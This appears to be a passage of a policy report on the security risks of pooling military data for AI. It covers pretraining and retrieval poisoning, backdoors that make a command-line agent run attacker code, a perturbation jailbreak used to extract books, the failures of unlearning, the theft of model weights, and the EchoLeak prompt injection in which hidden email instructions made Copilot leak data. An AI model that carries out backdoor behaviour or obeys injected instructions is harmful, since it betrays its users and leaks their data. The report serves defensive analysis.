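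Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous attack, which aimed to get an AI agent that works through a computer's command line to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic," which could easily appear in a user's own request. The military equivalent might be a folder named after a particular unit.

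The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data, roughly 500,000 documents, and then trained the model as an agent on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command about half the time when the trigger was present. When the researchers tried each request 32 times, the model issued the command at least once for 93 percent of the requests. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Documents that explained the rule linking the trigger to the command in plain prose, for example in a note about a routine repair, worked much better than imitation conversations, which a filter could spot more easily.

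This attack never succeeded with only 250 documents. It is also less clear that the outcome depends only on the number of documents. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a model with 1.7 billion parameters issued the command at least once for 21 percent of requests. A model with 4 billion parameters, which saw more clean text, did so for only 0.8 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance, but the results don't show the steady pattern of the gibberish experiment.

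An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a random web page would get that far. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections, 72 percent of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

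This has happened at least once on a small scale. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. The commercial models that the Pentagon buys are also trained on public text, so they could contain a backdoor before they are trained on any military data.

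Breaking into a military supply system is harder than posting a comment on the open web, but an intruder who succeeds has better than one-in-800 odds of getting a false record into the store. If the platform copies every record and checks none, nearly everything the intruder writes will get in.

### Every source is a way into every model

Adding clean data does little to weaken a backdoor, so a model trained on pooled data may be exposed to risk from every system that supplies it. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody plants enough records for a backdoor through a given source system. A model trained on data from that system alone has a 0.1 percent risk. If the risks are independent, a model trained on data from 437 such systems has a risk of 1 − 0.999⁴³⁷, or about 35 percent. With 700 sources, about as many as the War Data Platform had by mid-2026, the risk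 is about 50 percent.

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the example exaggerates the danger in some ways. Developers do not train every model on all the data, and a column of stock figures gives an attacker fewer options than free text or images. But the example shows why the number of sources matters. Sharing also creates a risk that the example omits. Several commands may train models on the same pooled data, so one successful attack could affect all of them. Keeping the raw data at separate sites does not remove this risk if the sites still train one model together.

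How a larger collection affects the risk of poisoning depends on what the attacker wants. If the aim is sabotage, the proportion of false records probably matters, and a silo's small dataset is easier to corrupt. An intruder who adds 500 false records to a unit's 1,000 true ones controls a third of the data. In a store with a million true records, the same 500 would hardly affect the averages.

A large collection can even help an attacker hide a backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the backdoor stayed hidden only when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With fewer clean examples, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned examples would therefore have trouble hiding a backdoor in a model trained on one unit's 500 records, but not in a model trained on every unit's records.

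### Documents planted for retrieval

Planting false documents for retrieval takes much less effort than planting a backdoor. The model typically receives only the few passages that the search ranks as most relevant, so the attacker needs a document that ranks among them and leads the model to a wrong answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that a few false documents can control a system's answer to a chosen question. The researchers added five false texts per targeted question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts. The system then gave the answer they wanted 97 percent of the time, although they had no access to the inner workings of the search software. Rewording the questions and filtering out unusual text did not adequately stop the attack.

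The size of the collection gave little protection because only the passages retrieved for a question reach the model. If a user asks how much weight a bridge can bear, millions of documents about fuel and medicine are irrelevant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks like *PoisonedRAG* work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and proposes an attack that works even when they don't.

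This gives pooling a possible advantage. If a unit's own files contain one engineer's report on the bridge, a single false report may compete with it. A shared store might hold four surveys by different organizations, so an attacker would have to add more than four false reports or make a false report more persuasive than the surveys. The surveys help only if they are independent, because four copies of one mistaken report, passed from system to system, would look like agreement.

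Defenders can add a reranker, a model that re-sorts search results before the main model sees them. The study *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that this defense helps but is insufficient. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also covers methods for tracing a wrong answer to the document that caused it and for limiting how much a few false documents can change an answer.

Recovering from a false document is easier than recovering from a poisoned model, because once someone finds the document, an administrator can delete it and later answers no longer draw on it. Orders that officers have already given because of it are harder to undo.

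### Tests on military pictures

Most poisoning research uses civilian data. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organization TNO, is an exception. The researchers collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to fine-tune two common models for finding objects in images. In some training pictures, they added a small colored square and labeled every vehicle as a military truck. An enemy might later paint the same square on a tank so that the model would mistake it for a truck.

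The attack was not very effective. With 20 percent of the pictures poisoned, it fooled the model at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent poisoned, it fooled the model 52 percent of the time at best, but the model's accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, which its developers would probably notice. The poisoned models also mistook many vehicles without the square for trucks, so the trigger did not cause all of the apparent successes.

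This result need not contradict the 250-document result, because the experiments measured different things. The TNO researchers never varied the amount of clean data, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned pictures or their share made the difference. The 40 percent share amounted to fewer than 600 pictures. The researchers also changed the label of every vehicle in a poisoned picture, a clumsy method that damages the model's general performance.

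They then built a detector using a program that learns to compress and redraw ordinary photographs. The detector flags pictures in which some small area is redrawn badly. Given one poisoned and one clean military picture, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. The program needed no military pictures for training, which is useful for a force that has no collection it knows to be clean.

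When poisoned data are rare, even a good detector flags mostly clean data. Suppose a store has a million pictures, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95 percent of the poisoned pictures but also flags 5 percent of the clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned pictures and about 50,000 clean ones. Analysts could discard everything it flags, but they would lose the clean pictures too, and about a dozen poisoned ones would remain in the store.

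### Looking for backdoors in finished models

The TrojAI program at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began work in 2020 on finding backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results. The program concentrated on trained models because organizations often get a model from someone else and cannot see the data it was trained on.

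The teams developed two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but it does much worse on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backward from the bad behavior to find an input that causes it. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the program's tests. Techniques developed for images usually needed a lot of work before they could handle text.

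They also found "natural trojans," which nobody had planted. If nearly every picture of a cow in the training data has grass behind it, a model may learn to look for grass. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. Inspectors may therefore be unable to tell an attack from a mistake, although they would want to fix both.

The program's methods could reduce the threat from a backdoor, but defenders could not be sure they had removed it. Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed word. They recommend several layers of defense, including selecting data carefully and monitoring models in use. Hu and colleagues also favor checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, because filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document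 to be effective.

### What one store can check

Because backdoors are so hard to find in a finished model, it makes sense to catch false data earlier. A shared store can help by letting people compare records that silos keep apart. If a depot reports 940 shells, but delivery records and firing reports imply that it should have 1,300, someone can investigate. To hide the difference, a person would have to falsify all three sources consistently. With silos, the owners would have to exchange files to make the same comparison.

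When investigators learn about a new attack or discover a trigger, a central team can also recheck all the stored data in one search, much as Microsoft could look for every victim of its stolen key. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them.

In May 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended several such defenses in *AI Data Security* (2025). The partners included the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning, and drift, in which new data gradually stops resembling the data a model learned from. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*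 says it sets out ten steps, beginning with the use of reliable sources. It also recommends digital signatures and records of provenance, CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports. The agencies encouraged, but did not order, defense companies and the owners of national security systems to review the guidance.

A digital signature reveals tampering. The depot's computer calculates a short code from the record and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record is the one the depot signed. If an intruder changes 940 to 490 in transit, the check fails.

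Cleaning also changes records, so a platform has to keep the signed original and sign each new version, noting who changed it and how. If investigators learn that a contractor's feed was false from March to June, they can use this provenance record to find the datasets and models that used the false data. Without the record, they face the same problem as South Korea's defense ministry with its missing gigabytes, and must either distrust every dataset and model or use them without knowing which are affected.

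Signatures do not show that a record is true. A dishonest clerk can sign a false record, and an intruder with a stolen key can sign anything, as the hackers who stole Microsoft's key did when they forged login tokens. The validation checks that the inspector general wanted for Advana have a similar limit. They would catch a count of minus 50 shells but accept a false count of 490, which is plausible and in the right format. These checks mainly stop accidents and careless attackers, while cross-checking has a better chance of stopping a careful attacker.

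Central checks also create a new target. An intruder who controls the cleaning software or the signing keys could falsify records from many sources and make them agree. Having separate teams, with separate accounts, manage the software and the keys would make this harder. The Biba rules would also help by keeping doubtful feeds out of important datasets, provided someone has labeled every feed's integrity accurately.

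A force also needs to plan for poisoned data that get past its defenses. Deleting a false record from the store does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and TrojAI found no reliable way to remove that learning. Developers would have to retrain the model without the record, which is possible only if they have kept the old training data and know which parts they can still trust.

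## How a model trained on pooled secrets can leak them

A trained model also keeps what it learns from true records, which is a problem when those records are secret. In early 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data (the research blog beSpacific reproduced the article's opening in *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*). Commercial models were already answering questions on classified networks, for example to analyze targets in Iran. According to the article, the new plan would go further because surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the models themselves.

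A defense official told the magazine that this training should make the models more accurate at certain tasks. A copy of a company's model would be trained in a data center accredited for classified government projects. The Defense Department would still own the data, though company employees with the right clearances might see some of it in rare cases. The official spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

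### What has happened since

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy AI on its networks for secret data and on its most highly classified systems. Some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). Using a model only to answer questions on a classified network, unlike training it there, does not change its weights, so the secrets in those questions need not stay in it.

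The terms of the agreements are mostly secret. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received almost no details and asked for the full text. She asked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and how the Pentagon had chosen the companies, but not about training on classified data. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the department's earlier AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that four companies agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes, for up to $200 million each, and that these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

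As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that any company had begun training a model on classified data. Meanwhile, a dispute with Anthropic had shown the Pentagon that it might need to replace a model suddenly. Anthropic wanted contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If Anthropic's models had been trained on secret files, the department would have had to repeat that training on each replacement, and then guard or destroy the old weights. Training models from several suppliers on the same secrets also leaves a military with several sets of weights to protect.

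### Leaks inside the organization

The military versions would stay on government systems, so the public could not simply ask them for secrets. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more worried about the department's own staff. He told *MIT Technology Review* that if everyone used the same model, people could get information from it that they were not cleared to see.

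Two former CIA analysts made a similar point in German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe...* (*Fortune*, 2026). Brian Raymond said that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst who works on Iraq has no reason to read what secret agents report about Chinese military technology, but could ask such an assistant for the agents' real names. Emily Harding, who now studies defense technology, called the problem a catch-22 because an assistant that has learned too little cannot do its job. Raymond has a commercial interest in this warning because he runs a company that prepares files for the main alternative to training. The article mentions no such interest for Harding, who reached much the same conclusion.

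The number of insiders could be very large. GenAI.mil, which is only for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). A model trained on secrets would have fewer users, but even a small fraction of 1.7 million is far more people than have access to any compartment.

### Why weights have no compartments

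A language model learns through a long series of small corrections. The training software gives it a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a single weight *w*, the correction is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × *g*

where *g* measures how much the error grows when *w* grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The next passage then shifts the same weights again.

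Suppose the first passage comes from a report on Iraq and the second from a report on China. After training on both, each weight is its starting value plus two corrections, and nobody can tell from the total how much came from each report. After billions of passages, a fact about a Chinese missile is spread over many weights, which also help the model to spell, translate and discuss Iraq. The weights therefore contain no separate record whose label could be checked against a reader's access rights, as a file system can do.

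The only safe approach is therefore to label the model as a whole. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, that label must carry the highest classification of anything in the training data, along with every compartment. If a command trains a model on the files of ten secret weapons programs, only people on all ten access lists may use it. That might include the general who supervises the programs and the technician who maintains their computers, but not the engineers the model was supposed to help. The command would be tempted to let the engineers use it anyway and rely on the model not to reveal information from files they aren't allowed to read.

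### How much text models memorize

The danger depends partly on how much of its training text a model can reproduce. Researchers distinguish memorization, which means the weights encode particular training passages, from extraction, which means getting those passages out. In the standard test, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

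Earlier experiments found that a model memorizes more as it gets larger, as a passage appears more often in the training data, and as the tester supplies more of the surrounding text. In other experiments, researchers extracted gigabytes of training text from various models and got around the safeguards of an early version of ChatGPT, according to the history in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (2025). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorize 0.1 to 10 percent of their training sequences, which would be 1,000 to 100,000 passages in a collection of a million. These are averages for particular models and tests, and they don't show which passages a model will have memorized.

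Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models that had safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 with the same kind of access as any paying customer. They gave each model the opening words of a novel and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the model reproduced a good part of the next few lines, they kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end or they hit their query limit.

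Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many versions of the request with random changes, such as swapped capitals and digits in place of letters, until one got through. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

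| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also shows unusually successful extractions. The researchers tried 11 copyrighted books, most of which another model had heavily memorized, according to an earlier study, and most attempts recovered no more than 10 percent of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. The companies have since released newer models, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can memorize hundreds of pages almost word for word without anyone intending it.

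### From novels to intelligence reports

Secret reports are harder to extract from a model than famous novels, though no public experiment has measured how much harder. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, whole and in quotations, while a spy's report may appear once. Anyone can also look up a novel's first sentence and prompt the model with it, but an attacker may not know how a secret report begins.

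Pooling may reduce the first difference. When agencies exchange files, the same report often ends up in several systems, in briefings that quote it and in summaries of those briefings. Developers can remove exact copies before training, but they will miss many partial ones. Adapting a finished model to military work can also mean training it on the same files several times, which has a similar effect to repeating them in the data. Military documents follow standard formats, so someone who knows how a source report begins can supply the opening words by typing the heading and the name of a region, then let the model continue.

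One failed attempt to extract a passage also doesn't mean that it is safe. Many tests always take the model's most likely next word, and *Probabilistic "Copies"* notes that this misses a lot of text that repeated random sampling would find. If a passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out on each attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting it. Most tests have also counted only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). A model that revealed an agent's name and village in a paraphrase would pass such a test.

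Tests can exaggerate the danger too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a model may produce a training passage without having memorized it, for instance because the prompt already contains the text or makes it easy to guess. Security staff should therefore test the model on similar documents that were not in its training data. If it completes 8 percent of the reports it trained on and 7 percent of those it did not, most of its successes come from the predictable phrasing of military reports. An enemy would also have trouble telling real secrets from invented ones, since a model that has not memorized an agent's name may make up one that looks equally convincing.

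### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to refuse questions about certain subjects, but this leaves most of the underlying information in the weights. The experiment with the novel shows how weak this protection can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards failed after 258 crudely altered versions of the request, which a simple program can send in minutes. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and still refused to continue after the first chapter. Refusals can slow extraction and make it more conspicuous, especially if the operator notices that one user has sent thousands of nearly identical requests.

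Refusal training also works better for information that no user should get, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because the model can refuse everyone. But an analyst working on China needs the same report that an analyst working on Iraq may not be allowed to see. The model would have to apply each user's clearance correctly every time, to facts that have no classification labels. A refusal can also reveal information, since refusing to discuss one particular valley suggests that something is there.

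The Pentagon may not want a model that refuses often. In a contract document obtained by The Intercept, it asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording, which does not appear in the signed agreement. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the reporter hours later to disregard that. The request apparently concerned the military's commands in general, not secrecy. Still, if the Pentagon pushes for fewer refusals, it can hardly rely on them to stop a model from revealing one compartment's secrets to people cleared only for another.

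### Trying to make a model forget

An agency may need to remove a secret from a model after training, either because it discovers that someone mislabeled a file or because it creates a new compartment around a subject the model has already learned. The reliable method is to train the model again without that material, which can cost as much as the first training. Cheaper methods, called "unlearning," adjust the finished weights so that the model stops giving the unwanted answers.

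A model can stop giving an answer while the information is still in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model. They then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues recovered knowledge more simply, by rounding the models' weights, which operators often do to save memory. Models that had kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget had 83 percent of it after their weights were rounded to four bits each.

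Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts from a later round of training are easier to remove than facts from the original training. That is mildly encouraging for a force that buys a finished model and adds its own secrets. But the force would need a way to prove that a secret was gone, and *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), still lists verifiable forgetting as a problem for future research.

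### Stealing the model itself

A thief can also copy the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection that carries a billion bits per second can move that in about 2.2 hours. Moving Advana's 65.7 petabytes at the same speed would take almost 17 years.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 13 billion parameters | 13 GB | Under 2 minutes |
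| The documents stolen from South Korea in 2016 | 235 GB | About 31 minutes |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| Everything in Advana in May 2025 | 65.7 PB | About 17 years |

At the average speed that the seller of the Tianjin data claimed, an intruder could copy the trillion-parameter model in under half an hour but would still need more than three years to copy Advana's data. Staying connected that long would make the intruder much more likely to get caught.

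Stolen weights are less valuable than this comparison suggests. One terabyte is about 1/66,000 of Advana's volume, so the weights could hold only a tiny part of the store, and they must also encode grammar, geography and everything else the model learned. A thief with the model gets fragments mixed with inventions, and cannot choose which fragments. A thief who knows where the war plans are would do better to steal those files, and the South Korean theft would have taken only half an hour at this speed. Weights are more useful to someone who wants a broad idea of what a force knows and has no time to search.

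Once the weights are on the thief's own computers, nobody logs or limits the thief's questions, and the thief can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to answer. Direct control over how the model picks its words also makes it easier to extract training text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier team with that kind of access to Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, recovered entire books from a short prompt.

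Defenders can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data its servers send out. This is practical because a model's answers are short, so the servers rarely need to send much. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes more than nine days, and a steady stream at the limit is easy to spot. The limit does not stop an administrator from copying data onto a portable drive. It also has to apply everywhere that holds a copy of the model, including the facility where a company's engineers trained it.

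### Looking secrets up instead

The main alternative is to keep secrets out of the model's weights and let it retrieve only the documents each user has permission to see. Suppose Raymond's Iraq analyst asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf.

1. **Index.** Before she asks anything, software has split the documents into passages and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores each embedding with the document's label.
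2. **Filter.** The system checks which labels she may read and excludes everything else.
3. **Retrieve.** It searches the remaining passages for the ones closest in meaning to her question and finds two recent naval reports.
4. **Answer.** The model receives her question and the two reports, and writes a reply.
5. **Discard.** When she finishes, the system deletes the reports and the conversation from the model's working memory.

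If she asks for the names of agents in China, the filter removes the reports on those agents before the search begins. The model wasn't trained on those reports either, so it can only draw on public sources or guess. Her colleague who works on China can ask the same model the same question and get an answer. Keeping the reports secret no longer depends on the model to withhold them, because it never receives anything the user isn't allowed to read.

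German describes a stricter version in which the analyst's assistant has its own library, which contains no China documents. This resembles keeping the data in silos, with better search. A single index with a filter is more useful to a force that wants to pool its data, because one installation can serve everybody, but a fault in the filter can expose everything in the index.

Retrieval is also easier to correct. If the analyst moves to another post, an administrator changes her access rights, and her next question gets different results. If the Pentagon drops a supplier, it can connect another company's model to the same library. The system can also record which documents it used for each answer, while nobody can identify the documents behind a fact that comes from the model's weights.

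But retrieval cannot replace every kind of training. Retrieval gives a model only a few passages at a time, so the model cannot learn what thousands of sonar recordings have in common. The official who expected better accuracy from training on classified data may well be right about such work. A force could train a model on less sensitive material and have it retrieve the rest, or keep separate models for separate compartments.

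### When the permissions are too broad

A filter applies the access rights administrators have set, which are often too broad. Manning was allowed to open the diplomatic cables. On an ordinary network, excess access may do little harm for years because most people never browse folders unrelated to their work, but an assistant searches all of those folders every time. The Iraq analyst might ask an innocent question about Basra and get a paragraph from an invasion plan because somebody once set that folder's access to "everyone." A force needs to correct its permissions before it connects an assistant, and it can look for mistakes by using test accounts to ask about subjects those accounts should not have access to.

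The filter also depends on the labels, and the Pentagon is starting to use AI to help assign those too. In October 2026, Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that helps officials classify information. The trial is to begin within six months, and if it succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In an earlier notice, the Air Force blamed the existing manual process for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

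Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. He also warned that automation could produce mistakes faster. If a system labeled the whole backlog and gave one page in 1,000 too low a classification, a retrieval filter would let the wrong people read 140,000 pages. Human reviewers might make more mistakes, but they would make them over decades, and different reviewers would make different ones. An attacker who works out what kind of page the software mislabels can search for more of them.

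### Filtering too late

Some systems search first and filter afterwards, which is easier to build because the search engine doesn't need to handle permissions. Suppose eight of the ten passages closest to the analyst's question belong to a compartment she is not in. If the system removes those eight, she gets a poor answer from the other two, even though the eleventh and twelfth passages might have been useful and open to her. If she can see that only two of ten results remain, she also learns that a compartment holds a lot about her subject.

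Giving the model all ten passages and instructing it not to reveal eight of them is much worse. This approach has every weakness of refusal training, and it also puts the secret text in the prompt word for word. A reranker that sorts the results before the filter runs also processes the forbidden passages, so it and its logs need the same protection as the documents.

Filtering before the search is safer, but the index must be updated whenever someone's access changes, or a person who left a compartment on Monday may still be reading its reports on Friday. The index is also sensitive. Chen and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered private information from embeddings, the lists of numbers stored in the index, so a thief who copies only the embeddings may recover some of the text.

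### Permitted facts that make a secret

A filter checks passages one at a time, so it cannot solve the aggregation problem. If an officer asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual is happening in a certain brigade, the assistant can gather the fuel orders, canceled leave and Arctic clothing request that together point to a deployment. Each passage got through the filter, but the answer may need a higher classification than any of them. A human analyst could have reached the same conclusion, but would have needed several days and a reason to look.

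A second program could check each answer before the user receives it, but it would need a complete list of secret conclusions, which would be among the most sensitive documents in the force. The system could instead give every answer the highest label of the passages used to produce it. This rule would keep a summary of a secret report from being labeled unclassified, but it would not protect the Arctic deployment, because all three sources had low labels. Labels would also rise steadily as people saved answers and the assistant used them to produce new ones, much as file labels rose on the ADEPT-50 computer in the 1960s.

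### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can also write a document that contains instructions for the assistant, an attack called indirect prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and it cannot always distinguish the user's request from a sentence in a file that looks like one.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organization's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put private information in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, which sent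 the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

The permissions in this case worked as intended. Copilot used only material the employee was allowed to read, then sent it to someone who was not allowed to see it. A military store that accepts reports from contractors, allies and captured computers would contain many documents written by outsiders, and the assistants of the officers with the widest access could leak the most.

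A classified network without an internet connection would block leaks through the browser. But an assistant that can save files or send messages could still put secrets where a spy or someone with a lower clearance can read them. Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to a lower classification level would keep secrets from moving down if the network enforced it on everything the assistant produces.

The simplest precaution is to limit what the assistant can do. An official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. That restriction keeps the department from using the assistant for a good deal of useful work, but it also prevents anyone from attacking the official's assistant by sending an email.

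Deleting each conversation keeps secrets out of later answers and the next model's training data, but investigators need a record of what the assistant retrieved and where it sent the result. The State Department caught the Microsoft intruders only because it had kept such logs. A force can store the record where the assistant cannot search it, under separate administrators. But that archive will contain every question the force's analysts and commanders have asked, and a foreign intelligence service might want it more than the documents.

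## How shared platforms fail, and who can switch them off

A force can lose the use of its data without anyone stealing or altering it. A fire or a missile can destroy the building that holds the servers, and a software fault can stop thousands of undamaged machines. A platform can become very slow because too many people use it and too few maintain it. The company that runs the service, or the government that buys it, can also decide to end it. A precaution against one of these may be useless against another. For example, a spare copy in the next building survives a software fault in the first but might not survive an air raid.

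### Why a second copy may not help

Engineers measure reliability as availability, the share of time a system works. A data store with 99 percent availability is down for about 88 hours a year. Suppose a force keeps a second copy elsewhere, also with 99 percent availability, and the two fail independently. Users lose access to the data only when both copies are down, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 of the time. So the pair is available 99.99 percent of the time and down for about 53 minutes a year.

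But both copies depend on one control plane. If it works 99.5 percent of the time, the availability of the whole system is

0.995 × 0.9999 = 0.9949, or about 99.5 percent.

| Arrangement | Availability | Time down in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 99% | 88 hours |
| Two independent copies | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Two copies, with a tenth of each one's downtime due to a shared cause | 99.89% | 9.5 hours |
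| Two independent copies behind one control plane | 99.49% | 45 hours |
| Three independent copies behind the same control plane | 99.50% | 44 hours |

The third copy saves less than an hour a year, so the money would be better spent on the control plane. Copies that share a power supply or an operating system are not fully independent, and the middle row shows that even a small overlap in their failures wipes out most of the benefit.

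Silos are less reliable than a shared store for a planner who needs data from several of them at once. If ten silos are each available 99 percent of the time, all ten will be working together only about 90 percent of the time. But when a shared store fails, everyone loses access to their data at once, much as a single theft exposes everyone's data in the expected-loss model. Average availability also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. An availability of 99.5 percent could mean seven minutes of downtime every day or a month-long outage every 16 years, and an enemy would try to cause the month-long outage during a war.

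### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for the country's civilian ministries. On September 26, 2025, batteries caught fire at its center in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down 551 others to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. About 85 percent of the 647 systems initially listed as offline stopped only because they were in the same building as the ones that burned.

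Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that two weeks later officials raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709. The center's own management system had also gone down, and until staff restored it they had no complete list of the systems they needed to repair.

The government first estimated that the 96 destroyed systems would take up to a month to recover (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). After three weeks, half of the 709 affected systems were running, including 77.5 percent of the most important grade and 40.9 percent of the least important, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. At the end of October, 78 systems were still down, and the government expected that restoring most of them would take part of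 November.

BEST Magazine reported that only one of the 96 systems destroyed at the center had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, using data from the office of the lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung, reported that none had disaster recovery in place. Both reports can be true, because a backup is a copy of the data, while disaster recovery means having other servers ready to run the system. A ministry with only a backup has to find machines, install the software and load the data before anyone can use the system, which helps explain why recovery took weeks.

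G-Drive, the system without a backup, was a shared drive that held 858 terabytes, with up to 30 gigabytes for each official. An interior ministry official described it as "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and said the loss was complete, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all their work on the drive. Offices that had used the drive less still had files on their own computers and lost less.

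### Drone strikes in the Gulf

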